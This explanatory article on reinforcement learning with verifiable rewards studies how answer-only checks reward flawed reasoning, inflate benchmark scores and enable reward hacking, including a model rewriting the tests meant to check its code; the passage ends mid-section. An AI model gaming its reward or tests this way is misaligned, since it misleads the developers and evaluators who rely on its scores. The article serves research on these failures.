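# Goodhart's law in narrow verifiable rewards: how shortcuts inflate benchmark scores in reasoning training

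## What does a verifiable reward check, and what does it leave out?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose final answers a program can check. The model writes out a solution, the program compares the final answer with a known one, and the training algorithm makes solutions with matching answers more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and programming. It has become a major step in producing reasoning models, which write a long chain of working before they answer.

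The check covers only part of what its designers want from the model. A model can therefore earn the reward by a shortcut, without using the ability the reward is meant to measure. It may recall the answer, apply a memorised pattern of solution steps because the problem looks familiar, or guess. If the same shortcuts work on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), the benchmark score rises too. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. Researchers disagree about how much of the reported progress comes from this effect, since the same training also appears to build ability that carries over to new problems.

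The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly published training recipe. Until then, developers had mostly trained chat models against a reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced that network with a verification function, which returns a fixed number if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The simplest check compares a final answer with a known one, but the term now covers more than mathematics. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes unit tests for programs and checks of citations against retrieved documents.

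### One problem, eight attempts

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a typical competition problem: for how many whole numbers n greater than 1 is 2^24 a perfect nth power? The answer is 7, because n must divide 24, and 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. This problem belongs to a test set, so a careful laboratory would keep it out of training, but the training problems look much like it.

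The model first receives the problem inside a chat format, the fixed wording and markers that surround every prompt. In *DeepSeek-R1*, its report on an early and influential reasoning model, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used a format with the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. For mathematics, the final answer must appear in a set place, such as a box. The model then produces several complete responses, called rollouts, to the same problem. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 rollouts per question, each up to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) long at the start of training.

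The verifier, the program that determines which rollouts earn the reward, then extracts the boxed answer and compares it with the reference answer. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. DeepSeek-AI added a second, equally weighted reward for using the tags correctly. The comparison usually tests for equivalence, so 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes the whole reward as one such test.

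The last step is the update of the model. A common algorithm for it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. (That work still used a learned reward model. GRPO and verifiable rewards are separate inventions, and the Tulu team used an older algorithm, PPO.) PPO trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well a response should be expected to do. GRPO drops this network and uses the other rollouts on the same problem as the yardstick. Each rollout gets an advantage:

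A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards.

Suppose G is 8, and two rollouts have 7 in the box while six have something else. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each accepted rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on the group size and on how the standard deviation is computed. Dividing by 7 instead of 8 in the standard deviation changes them to +1.62 and −0.54. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make the tokens of accepted rollouts more probable and those of rejected rollouts less probable. A clipping rule limits how much any one rollout can contribute to the update, and there is usually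 a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose one of the two accepted rollouts lists the divisors of 24 and counts them, while the other writes a few confused lines about powers of two and then guesses 7. Both have a reward of 1, so both get +1.73. The formula doesn't use the lines above the box. The second rollout is a false positive, a response that the verifier accepts although it fails the intended task. Here, the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong.

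When the reward depends only on the outcome, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token of a response that response's advantage, so the confused lines gain +1.73 along with the guess. A rollout that finds all the divisors but forgets to leave out the 1 and boxes 8 gets −0.58 on every token, including the correct ones. The original formula also averages each rollout's contribution over its length. A 40-token guess and a 400-token derivation therefore have the same total weight, so each token of the guess counts ten times as much as each token of the derivation.

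How much an accepted rollout gains depends on how the rest of its group did:

| Accepted rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted one | Advantage of each rejected one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the pattern as a bias of the method, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the advantages on questions where nearly all of the model's answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A lucky guess therefore gets the largest advantage on the hardest problems. One lucky guess does not determine what a model learns, because unlucky guesses on other problems are penalized in the same way.

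### Why laboratories accepted so crude a check

A rule that compares a model's final answer with the reference answer takes almost no compute and needs no second large network. It is also precise about whether the two match, at least when the problem has a single unambiguous answer. Wu and colleagues give both reasons for the method's appeal in mathematics.

The third reason is that a learned reward model is easier to fool. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that DeepSeek-AI kept such models out of its reasoning training because it had seen them fall to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds responses that score well without being what people wanted. In the paper's example, the reward from a helpfulness reward model rose during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek-AI therefore used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700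 steps in its final training stage. *Tulu 3* also recommends against adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward, because they seemed mainly to add noise.

DeepSeek-AI also chose deliberately not to grade the reasoning. It hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover, so it rewarded correct final answers and let the model work out how to reach them. Training raised the average score of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 edition of a hard school mathematics contest. Grading each step would have required a learned model that could follow long mathematical arguments, and that model would have been open to the same kind of hacking. The simple check is more robust because it examines so little of what the model writes.

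### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law takes its name from a 1975 article on British monetary policy by Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England. He argued that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". For example, a central bank may notice that two quantities move together. If it then starts to control one in order to steer the other, they may stop moving together.

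Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on an earlier chapter by Keith Hoskin: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing in 1997 about audit in British universities and used examinations as her example. She observed that the more good examination results are expected, the less well they distinguish between students.

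In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) treat the reward as a proxy that correlates with the true objective over some range of behaviour but doesn't match it everywhere. Under Goodhart's law, optimising the proxy at first improves the true objective too, but past some point the correlation breaks down and further optimisation makes the true objective worse. To measure how often this happens, they built small artificial environments (grids, trees and random networks of states), drew pairs of true and proxy rewards, and optimised the proxy with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Nothing in these environments resembles a language model, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often reasoning training goes wrong.

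In RLVR, the proxy is a matching answer, and the true objective is the ability to solve problems of that kind. In the most dramatic failure, ability would fall while reward rose. A weaker failure, in which both may rise but the score rises faster, deserves at least as much attention. The score then correctly shows improvement but overstates how much, which matters a lot when comparing two models or training methods by their scores.

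### Two gaps, and how narrow a reward can be

A model can reach a right answer without sound reasoning, as in the lucky 7. It can also earn a high benchmark score without general ability. It might reason soundly through every problem on a benchmark and still fail on a related topic, or it might score well because the problems or their answers were in its training data (contamination). Preventing one kind of failure does not prevent the other. A perfect grader of reasoning steps would pass a flawless derivation that the model had memorised, and brand-new problems would still let some guesses through.

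Early RLVR work showed signs of the second gap. The Tulu team trained separately on grade-school word problems, competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. Scores improved on the matching test set each time, but *Tulu 3* warns that this does not necessarily raise the average across all evaluations, which typically fell as the model moved further from its starting point. Tu and colleagues consider RLVR effective where answers are checkable, but they treat the claimed gains in reasoning as provisional until better-controlled measurements support them.

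Both gaps should depend on reward narrowness, which is how little of the intended ability the reward tests. Narrowness has three parts: the portion of the response that the reward checks, the size of the answer space, and the range of problems. The training data in *DeepSeek-R1* illustrate all three. The accuracy reward for a mathematics problem checks the final answer, which may be a single digit after thousands of tokens of working, while the reward for a programming problem runs the entire program against hidden tests.

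The answer space varies just as much. DeepSeek-AI's 22,000 science questions are multiple choice, with four to eight options. On a question with four options, 16 blind guesses include at least one correct answer 99% of the time. If the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, that falls to 1.6%. DeepSeek-AI also left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, so writing proofs, a large part of what mathematicians do, never earned any reward.

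This is a working definition, because no agreed measure of narrowness exists. A task can be narrow by one of the three parts and broad by another. Multiple-choice questions drawn from every science cover a wide range of topics but have few possible answers, while long sums cover a small range but have many possible answers. The definition doesn't establish which of the two is narrower overall.

### Benchmarks and score inflation

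Most of the evidence on mathematical reasoning comes from a handful of benchmarks, whose sizes Wu and colleagues list:

- MATH-500 has 500 competition problems from the larger MATH collection, in five levels of difficulty.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students with 30 problems a year, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.
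- AMC takes its 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the stage before AIME.
- LiveMathBench is a newer collection, with 100 problems in the version of May 2025, which makes it useful for testing models that came out earlier.

On a set of 30 problems, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so laboratories often sample many responses per problem and average the results. For AIME, DeepSeek-AI sampled 64 responses per problem and reported the mean share of correct responses as pass@1. A related metric, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct. These scores normally depend only on the final answer, as does the training reward. A lucky guess therefore counts as a success in both, so the benchmark cannot reveal a weakness it shares with the reward.

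Score inflation is the part of a benchmark gain that does not carry over to equivalent problems outside the benchmark. Suppose that the base model, before reinforcement learning, solves 50% of a benchmark and 50% of a fresh set of equal difficulty. After training, it solves 75% of the benchmark and 65% of the fresh set. Of the 25 points gained on the benchmark, 15 carried over and 10 are inflation. This calculation depends on the two sets being equivalent, which is hard to ensure. If training raises the score less on the fresh problems simply because they are harder, the calculation will count real learning as inflation. It can also miss inflation that predates the reinforcement learning. A base model that had already memorised half the benchmark would start with too high a score, and its later gain might appear free of inflation.

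## How can an answer be right when the reasoning is not?

The lucky 7 was a false positive, meaning a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. Researchers have read many such solutions closely and keep finding the same few shortcuts.

### Shortcuts in mathematical solutions

The simplest shortcut is to recall the answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, tested for this by making a 4-billion-parameter model answer competition problems without any working. They collected its 64 most probable answers to each problem. For one AIME problem, these included 1012, 675, 808 and the correct answer, 809. Depending on the benchmark, the right answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of problems. Picking 64 different whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would include the right one 6.4% of the time. Allowing 64 candidates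 makes the test lenient, but the model clearly has some access to the answer before it reasons.

A solution template can also produce the right answer on a problem that does not meet its conditions. For example, dividing both sides of x² = 2x by x gives x = 2, but the step is valid only if x is not zero. The answer is correct if the problem asks for the positive solution, but it misses x = 0 if the problem asks for every solution. A cruder example from Mang and colleagues is simplifying 16/64 by striking out the two 6s, which happens to give the correct answer, 1/4. The same trick also turns 13/34, which is about 0.38, into 1/4.

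Some solutions guess a rule from small cases. A model computes n² + n for n = 1, 2 and 3, gets an even number each time, and concludes that the result is even for every n. The conclusion is true, but three cases don't prove it. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 1 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41 × 41. Much stronger models do this too. On a problem about the 2,023rd row of a number triangle, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet worked out the early rows, found that a key quantity had the same value at 21 as at 1, and concluded without proof that it repeats forever.

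A flawed solution can reach the right answer when its errors cancel. In an example from *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), Jo is on page 90 of a 210-page book, she was on page 60 an hour ago, and the problem asks how many hours of reading remain. The solution subtracts the wrong way round and finds that she read −30 pages in the hour. It then drops the minus sign without explanation and divides the remaining 120 pages by 30 to get 4, which is correct. Mang and colleagues describe a problem that asks for the numerator plus the denominator of a probability. The true probability is 7/22 and a faulty method gives 9/20, but the sum is 29 in both cases.

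Some solutions reach the correct answer through an unexplained jump, which Mang and colleagues call a miracle step. In one example they describe, the model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line writes x = 73, the correct answer.

### Six types of flaw

To sort these cases, Mang and colleagues took 170 problems from AIME 2024, MATH-500, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench. They sampled four solutions to each from Qwen3-4B, a small open model they had trained with a plain outcome reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the 680 solutions alongside reference solutions and drafted a list of failure types. Four PhD students with substantial mathematical training then judged whether each solution's reasoning was flawed and, if so, assigned a type from the list or described a new one. The students could use web search and language models. They discarded five problems, mostly because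 they couldn't follow the mathematics or were unsure of their judgment.

| Type | What goes wrong | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | The solution divides by x, say, without checking that x is not zero | 34 | 26% |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method happens to give the right number | 22 | 17% |
| Inductive overgeneralization | A few cases stand in for a proof | 21 | 16% |
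| Miracle steps | The right result appears without a derivation | 21 | 16% |
| Unverified assumptions | The solution assumes, say, that a triangle is equilateral, and it is | 18 | 14% |
| Outcome irrelevance | An error has no effect on the final answer | 15 | 11% |

The types overlap, and one solution illustrates three of the six. In a problem about two unknown functions, the model makes two guesses that fail, then states the correct pair without deriving it. It checks the pair only for n = 1, declares it the general solution, and miscalculates a term that turns out not to matter. The shares describe the mix of flaws in one small model's work and could be quite different for another model.

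Of the types of flaw, miracle steps most strongly suggest recall. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without writing out its reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, against 63% of those with other flaws. They argue that the problems are too hard and the answers too varied for luck to explain this, and suspect that many of the answers were in the model's pretraining data. They concede that the link is only a correlation. Easy-to-guess answers would raise both the recall rate and the number of miracle steps, and a gap of 20 points on so few cases can't rule that out.

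### How common are they?

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model solved problems from DAPO-Math, a widely used training set, and another model checked the solutions with right answers for invalid steps. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used Claude to examine 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning, and later audited the trained model's correct answers on test problems.

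These models are small or fairly old. The best recent measurement on stronger models uses physics questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. It excluded multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

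| Solutions with right answers | Flawed | Judge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B after outcome training, four mathematics benchmarks | 38% (152 of 403) | Human annotators | Mang and colleagues |
| The same 403 solutions | 46% (185 of 403) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mang and colleagues |
| Three models on DAPO-Math | 20% to 40% | Qwen3-32B | Ding and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B after plain RLVR, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 | 15.5% and 10.9% | Qwen3-32B | Ding and colleagues |
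| Qwen2.5-Math-7B before reinforcement learning | 26.28% | Claude | Ye and colleagues |
| The same model after GRPO, test problems | 8% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ye and colleagues |
| Three frontier models of early 2026, physics | 16% (24 of 154) | Physicists and language models, with adjudication | Yeadon and colleagues |

The rows in this table use different problems and standards, so they are a poor basis for ranking models. Still, the rate is roughly a quarter to a third for small models on competition mathematics, and it appears lower, though not zero, for larger or better-trained ones.

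Right answers are more likely to rest on flawed reasoning when the problems are hard. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which their small model had sometimes found the right answer but never by sound reasoning. They gave each question once to the leading models of September 2025. Human annotators found flaws in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers chose questions that invite flawed reasoning, so these rates don't show how common it is in ordinary use. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes even higher rates of flawed reasoning found by Mahdavi and colleagues, who graded solutions to 455 shortlisted problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad by hand. Only 12.5% of the right answers from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, came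 with a fully correct solution, and none of DeepSeek-R1's did. Those models are now outdated, and olympiad graders expect a complete proof, which few of the training problems in RLVR require.

### How far can a model judge be trusted?

Most of these rates depend on a language model's judgment, and so on the instructions it was given. Mang and colleagues gave Gemini the problem, the reference answer and the solution, and told it to look for "errors, logical flaws, or imprecise points". Mistakes that the solution itself corrected did not count. Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-32B check a solution paragraph by paragraph and return the number of the first paragraph with an error, or −1 if there was none.

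Gemini was instructed to find imprecision, and it flagged too many solutions as flawed. It flagged 388 solutions from two differently trained models, and the human annotators agreed about 295 of them, or 76%. It missed only 9 of the 304 that the humans thought flawed. (The 98.1% precision that Mang and colleagues report is for Gemini's verdict that a solution is sound.) Gemini's rates are therefore too high, which accounts for the difference between 46% and 38% in the table.

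Qwen3-32B is a better-balanced judge. On a test set of right answers with known flaws, 85.1% of the solutions it flagged were flawed, and it caught 90.8% of the flawed ones. If the same accuracy holds on training problems, a measured rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of 30 × 0.851/0.908, or about 28%. Ding and colleagues also inspected 20 right answers per benchmark from their 32-billion-parameter model by hand and found 4 flawed solutions on AIME 2024 and 1 on AIME 2025. These counts are compatible with the judge's figures, but samples of 20 would be compatible with a wide range. Smaller judges did worse. Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught nearly every flaw, but about three in ten of its flags were wrong, and such models tended to flag trivial issues like an unsimplified fraction.

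Judges also make the opposite mistake and approve flawed proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes verifiers that repeat a flawed argument word for word and then approve it. On average, small open models missed flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than frontier models did. A stricter prompt brought the misses close to zero for most models, but a judge that rejects nearly every proof would also miss very few flawed ones.

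Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in solutions, with and without a reference answer known to be correct. With it, the models caught 30 points more of the flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but they showed no sign of improvement on flawed solutions that ended in a right one. A reference answer helps a judge check the final answer, which was already right in the second group.

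Human annotators also disagree, so they are not a perfect standard for calibration. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% on which step was the first wrong one. A difference of five points between two models or training methods probably lies within this noise, but a rate of flawed solutions of 20% or more on competition mathematics is too high to be explained by it, particularly since human annotators found 38% in the one large sample they checked.

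### Do flawed solutions fade as the model improves?

There is a simple reason to expect that they would. Ye and colleagues write α for the probability that a model reasons validly and ε for the chance that invalid reasoning lands on the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the expected reward is

α + ε(1 − α)

and the flawed share of accepted solutions is ε(1 − α) divided by that sum. Suppose ε is 10%. On a problem where the model reasons validly 20% of the time, flawed solutions make up 29% of the accepted ones. Where it reasons validly 60% of the time, they make up 6%.

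Ding and colleagues grouped problems by how often a model solved them. Among solutions that reached the right answer, flawed ones were common on problems the model rarely solved and much less common on problems it usually solved. They treat these groups as stages of learning and conclude that flawed solutions are stepping stones that become rarer as a model masters a problem. But they compared different problems at a single point in time and did not follow a model as it learned.

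When they did train a model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the outcome was different. Its accuracy on the training problems rose steadily while the flawed share of its right answers stayed at about 30%, so the total number of flawed solutions grew. By the formula, if accuracy rises from 30% to 60% and the flawed share stays at 30%, ε must rise from about 11% to about 31%, which means that invalid reasoning reaches the right answer much more often. This would be expected if training strengthens shortcuts, but there is another possible explanation. As the model improves, it begins to get right answers on problems it always got wrong before, and these new right answers are the most likely to rest on flawed reasoning. The average can then stay at 30% even if the flawed share falls on every problem.

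Ye and colleagues, by contrast, started from the same model and found a flawed share of 26.28% before training and 8% after it. The later audit used test problems, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they are still hard to reconcile with a constant 30%. The two groups trained on different data and measured the flawed share with different judges and problems, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Whether plain RLVR reduces the flawed share will remain an open question until someone tracks the same problems with the same judge.

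There is better evidence that flawed solutions help early on. Ding and colleagues ran a trial in which flawed solutions earned the same negative reward as wrong answers. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first than under the ordinary reward, but ended higher. A model that can't yet produce sound solutions gets little guidance from a reward that accepts only sound ones.

### Slips and unsound methods

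All these rates count both careless writing and reasoning that would fail on the next problem. A case from Mang and colleagues shows how different the two can be. A process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2, and reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started.

The outcome-trained model treated each of the three operations as a whole application, so it reversed the process twice instead of six times. It still got the correct answer, (−7, −1), because two applications of this particular process always return a point to where it started. A model trained with a different reward found this fact, used it to derive the answer, and then miswrote one coordinate in an unnecessary final check. Both solutions count as false positives. For most other processes, the first model's miscounting would give a wrong answer,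 but the second model's derivation would still work with small changes.

*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) uses this distinction in its grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 separately classified 239 correct AIME rollouts as rigorous, flawed in ways the answer doesn't depend on, flawed in ways it does depend on, or doubtful. The two judges agreed on 228 of them. The categories are therefore usable, although agreement between two language models doesn't prove their judgments right.

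The six types can be roughly divided in the same way. Numerical coincidences and miracle steps, which make up 43 of the 131 cases, are unsound by definition. The 15 cases of outcome irrelevance are mostly slips. The other 73 fall between these two groups. A student who forgets to mention that x is not zero may know it, and one who assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral may have seen the theorem. If a third of the flaws are clearly unsound and 38% of the small model's right answers are flawed, then about one right answer in eight rests on an unsound method. The true share of methods that would fail on other problems must be somewhat higher, since some of the 73 would fail too.

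In stronger models, a larger share of the flaws are probably slips and omissions. The flaws that Mang and colleagues describe in GPT-5 are overlooking a possible arrangement of points on a line and not checking whether a denominator could be zero. They also note that o4-mini wrote so tersely that its method was hard to assess, which may have raised its rate of flawed reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues count any false statement as an error, even if it doesn't affect the conclusion, but they do not count a plausible claim that lacks a proof. Their 16% may therefore include harmless slips and miss arguments with unjustified steps.

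Another test uses no judges. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) takes correct rollouts from two newer 30-billion-parameter reasoning models, cuts off the last tenth of the thinking, and has the model finish again. If the reasoning had already settled the answer, the new ending should nearly always reach the same one. For short rollouts in particular, it often does not. A wrong ending may come from a slip in the final steps, but a short solution whose answer changes on a second try looks more like a guess.

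Some flawed solutions also fail to teach the model anything. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) tracked problems that three small models initially solved less than 10% of the time. The models never improved on 17% to 30% of these problems, although they occasionally reached the right answer and earned the reward. The rewarded solutions often contained incoherent or wrong steps. If the method had been sound but poorly explained, rewarding it should have improved the models' results, so the method itself was probably at fault on these problems.

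### Is there a loophole at all?

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) remark in passing in *Countdown-Code* that answer matching and the true objective "nearly coincide" in mathematics, which leaves a model nothing to exploit. They therefore built a programming task to study cheating, because a model can rewrite the test that is supposed to check its code but cannot edit the answer key of a mathematics problem.

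They are right almost by definition if the objective is a correct final answer. If the objective is the ability to solve problems of that kind, the rates above are evidence against them, though weaker evidence than a figure like 40% suggests. Human annotators working with Mang and colleagues judged the reasoning sound for most right answers on AIME, AMC and MATH-500 problems, and many of the flawed solutions are only careless. On OlympiadBench, however, they found flaws in the reasoning for 124 of 236 right answers (53%), and the results on the olympiad shortlist were worse. An accepted answer is therefore evidence of valid reasoning, but only weak evidence on olympiad problems.

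A shortcut matters more in training if the model can repeat it. A model can't plan for two errors to cancel, so rewards for that are close to noise. But it can learn to assume symmetry, generalize from the first three cases or write down a remembered answer. Competition problems tend to reward all of these habits because their answers are so often neat. The answer check penalizes such a habit only when it produces a wrong number.

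The claim that the two objectives nearly coincide is most plausible for a strong model on problems it usually solves, and least plausible on problems it rarely solves, where flawed solutions make up the largest share of the accepted ones. GRPO also gives each accepted rollout its largest advantage on these rarely solved problems.

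## Why does training strengthen shortcuts that the check accepts?

A sound derivation and a solution template that happens to give the right answer earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either. How often the trained model produces each one depends on how often the base model did and on how the algorithm uses rewards to update the model. If training reaches the exact optimum of a common objective for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), accepted responses keep the same relative proportions they had in the base model. Training by small gradient steps, however, tends to favour whichever accepted response is already more likely.

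### At the optimum, training acts as a filter

The penalty that keeps RLVR close to a reference copy of the model, usually the base model, is typically the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from the model in training, where π is a response's current probability and π_ref its probability under the reference. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't help, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must have the same value for every response y with reward r(y). Solving for the probability gives

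π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating on evidence, with the base model as the prior belief and the exponential term as the evidence. The formula holds for any reward. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), training on human preferences and training on verifiable rewards differ only in where r comes from.

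A verifiable reward is usually either 0 or 1. At the optimum, training multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z, and that of every rejected response by 1/Z. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, therefore describe RLVR at this optimum as a filter. It raises the total probability of accepted responses but keeps their odds relative to each other the same as in the base model.

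Suppose the base model derives the answer to one kind of benchmark problem 10% of the time, reaches it with a solution template 20% of the time, and fails 70% of the time. The verifier accepts the template's answers because they are right. On altered versions of these problems, the template always gives a wrong answer. The base model therefore scores 30% on the benchmark and 10% on the altered versions.

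With β = 1, the factor exp(1/β) is about 2.72, Z is 0.7 + 0.3 × 2.72 ≈ 1.52, and the benchmark score rises to 54%. With β = 0.2, the score rises to 98%. As β goes to 0, the failures disappear and the score approaches 100%. The ratio of derivations to templates is still 1 to 2, so the score on the altered problems approaches 33%.

Of the 70 points gained on the benchmark, 23 come from derivations and 47 from templates. Measured against the altered problems, those 47 points are score inflation. The template would be less likely to fail on most fresh problems. If it worked on half of them, the score on fresh problems would rise from 20% to 67%, and 23 of the 70 points would be inflation.

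The rest of the gain is real, since the model is more than three times as likely to derive the answer as it was before training. If the verifier accepts every correct response, true ability on a training problem cannot fall at this optimum, because training multiplies the probability of each accepted response by at least 1.

The example depends on several simplifications:

- The verifier accepts every derivation.
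- Training reaches the exact optimum on each problem separately, although a real network uses the same parameters for all problems.
- The model chooses between derivation and template on an altered problem just as it does on the original. The formula covers only the problems in training, so this is an extra assumption. If the altered wording triggered the template less often, the score would be higher.
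- The base model already finds an accepted response some of the time. Multiplication cannot raise a probability of zero, which is why the base model's pass@k matters to the debate over whether RLVR adds new abilities.

### A constant mix can look like a change

The filter preserves the share of flawed solutions among right answers on each problem, but not across all problems. Suppose the base model solves an easy problem 80% of the time, with 10% of its right answers flawed, and a hard problem 10% of the time, with 60% flawed. Across both problems, flawed solutions make up 0.14/0.90, or 16%, of the right answers. Strong filtering brings both pass rates close to 100%, so the two problems count about equally and the overall flawed share rises to about 35%, even though the share on each problem hasn't changed.

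Li and colleagues derive the size of this effect in general and calculate a rise of 5.7 percentage points for their own test environment, so they average the share problem by problem. The same effect may explain why Ding and colleagues found that the flawed share stayed constant during training.

### Small steps favour the response that is ahead

In practice, training takes many small steps, often with a weak KL penalty or none. To see what the steps do, give each response to a problem its own adjustable score, called a logit, and let a higher logit mean a higher probability. A step along the gradient of the average reward changes the logit of response y at the rate π(y)(r(y) − J), where J is the pass rate, the share of responses that the verifier accepts. The factor π(y) is there because the model samples a common response more often, so training reinforces it more often. For two accepted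 responses, the difference between their rates is

d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − J)

Li and colleagues call this the rich-get-richer behaviour of policy gradients and credit it to earlier work. Training shifts the odds towards whichever response is already more likely, and the shift slows as the pass rate approaches 100%.

In the example, the template starts at 20% and the derivation at 10%, so the pass rate starts at 30%. The log odds of the template over the derivation therefore grow at a rate of (0.2 − 0.1) × 0.7 = 0.07, whereas the filter would leave them unchanged. The table shows how these percentages change under the formula, treating each of the three outcomes as a single response. The figures are calculated for this example and do not come from an experiment.

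| Benchmark score | Altered problems, filter | Altered problems, gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 17% | 15% |
| 75% | 25% | 17% |
| 90% | 30% | 15% |
| 99% | 33% | 7% |

With gradient steps, the score on the altered problems peaks at about 17%, then falls back to its starting value of 10% by the time the benchmark score reaches 97%. This form of Goodhart's law, in which true performance falls as the benchmark score rises, cannot occur at the KL optimum. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would change how fast a single problem goes through these stages, but not the stages themselves, as long as the steps are small and no clipping occurs.

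By the same arithmetic, training can also remove shortcuts. If the base model derived the answer 20% of the time and used the template 10% of the time, a trained model that scored 90% on the benchmark would score 75% on the altered problems, compared with 60% under the filter. This is one possible reason Ye and colleagues found fewer flawed solutions after training than before it. The drift does the most harm where shortcuts outnumber derivations in the base model, which is most likely on problems the model rarely solves.

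The formula compares individual responses, not methods. Suppose the model writes the template in 20 ways, each with a probability of 1%, but always writes the derivation the same way, with a probability of 10%. The drift then favours the derivation, although the template is twice as common overall. In a real network, similar wordings share much of their computation, and their probabilities probably rise and fall together, so this effect should be weaker than in this example.

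Li and colleagues caution that the formula can fail under Adam, the usual optimiser, which adjusts its steps using past gradients. With Adam, an accepted wrong answer that starts behind the correct one can overtake it, which the formula rules out. They also caution that training on one problem changes the model's behaviour on others, so errors that many problems share follow additional rules.

### What a KL penalty preserves

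A stronger KL penalty brings training closer to the filter. Li and colleagues tested this on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could compute the exact probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one particular wrong answer. These false positives therefore had wrong answers, unlike the template's solutions.

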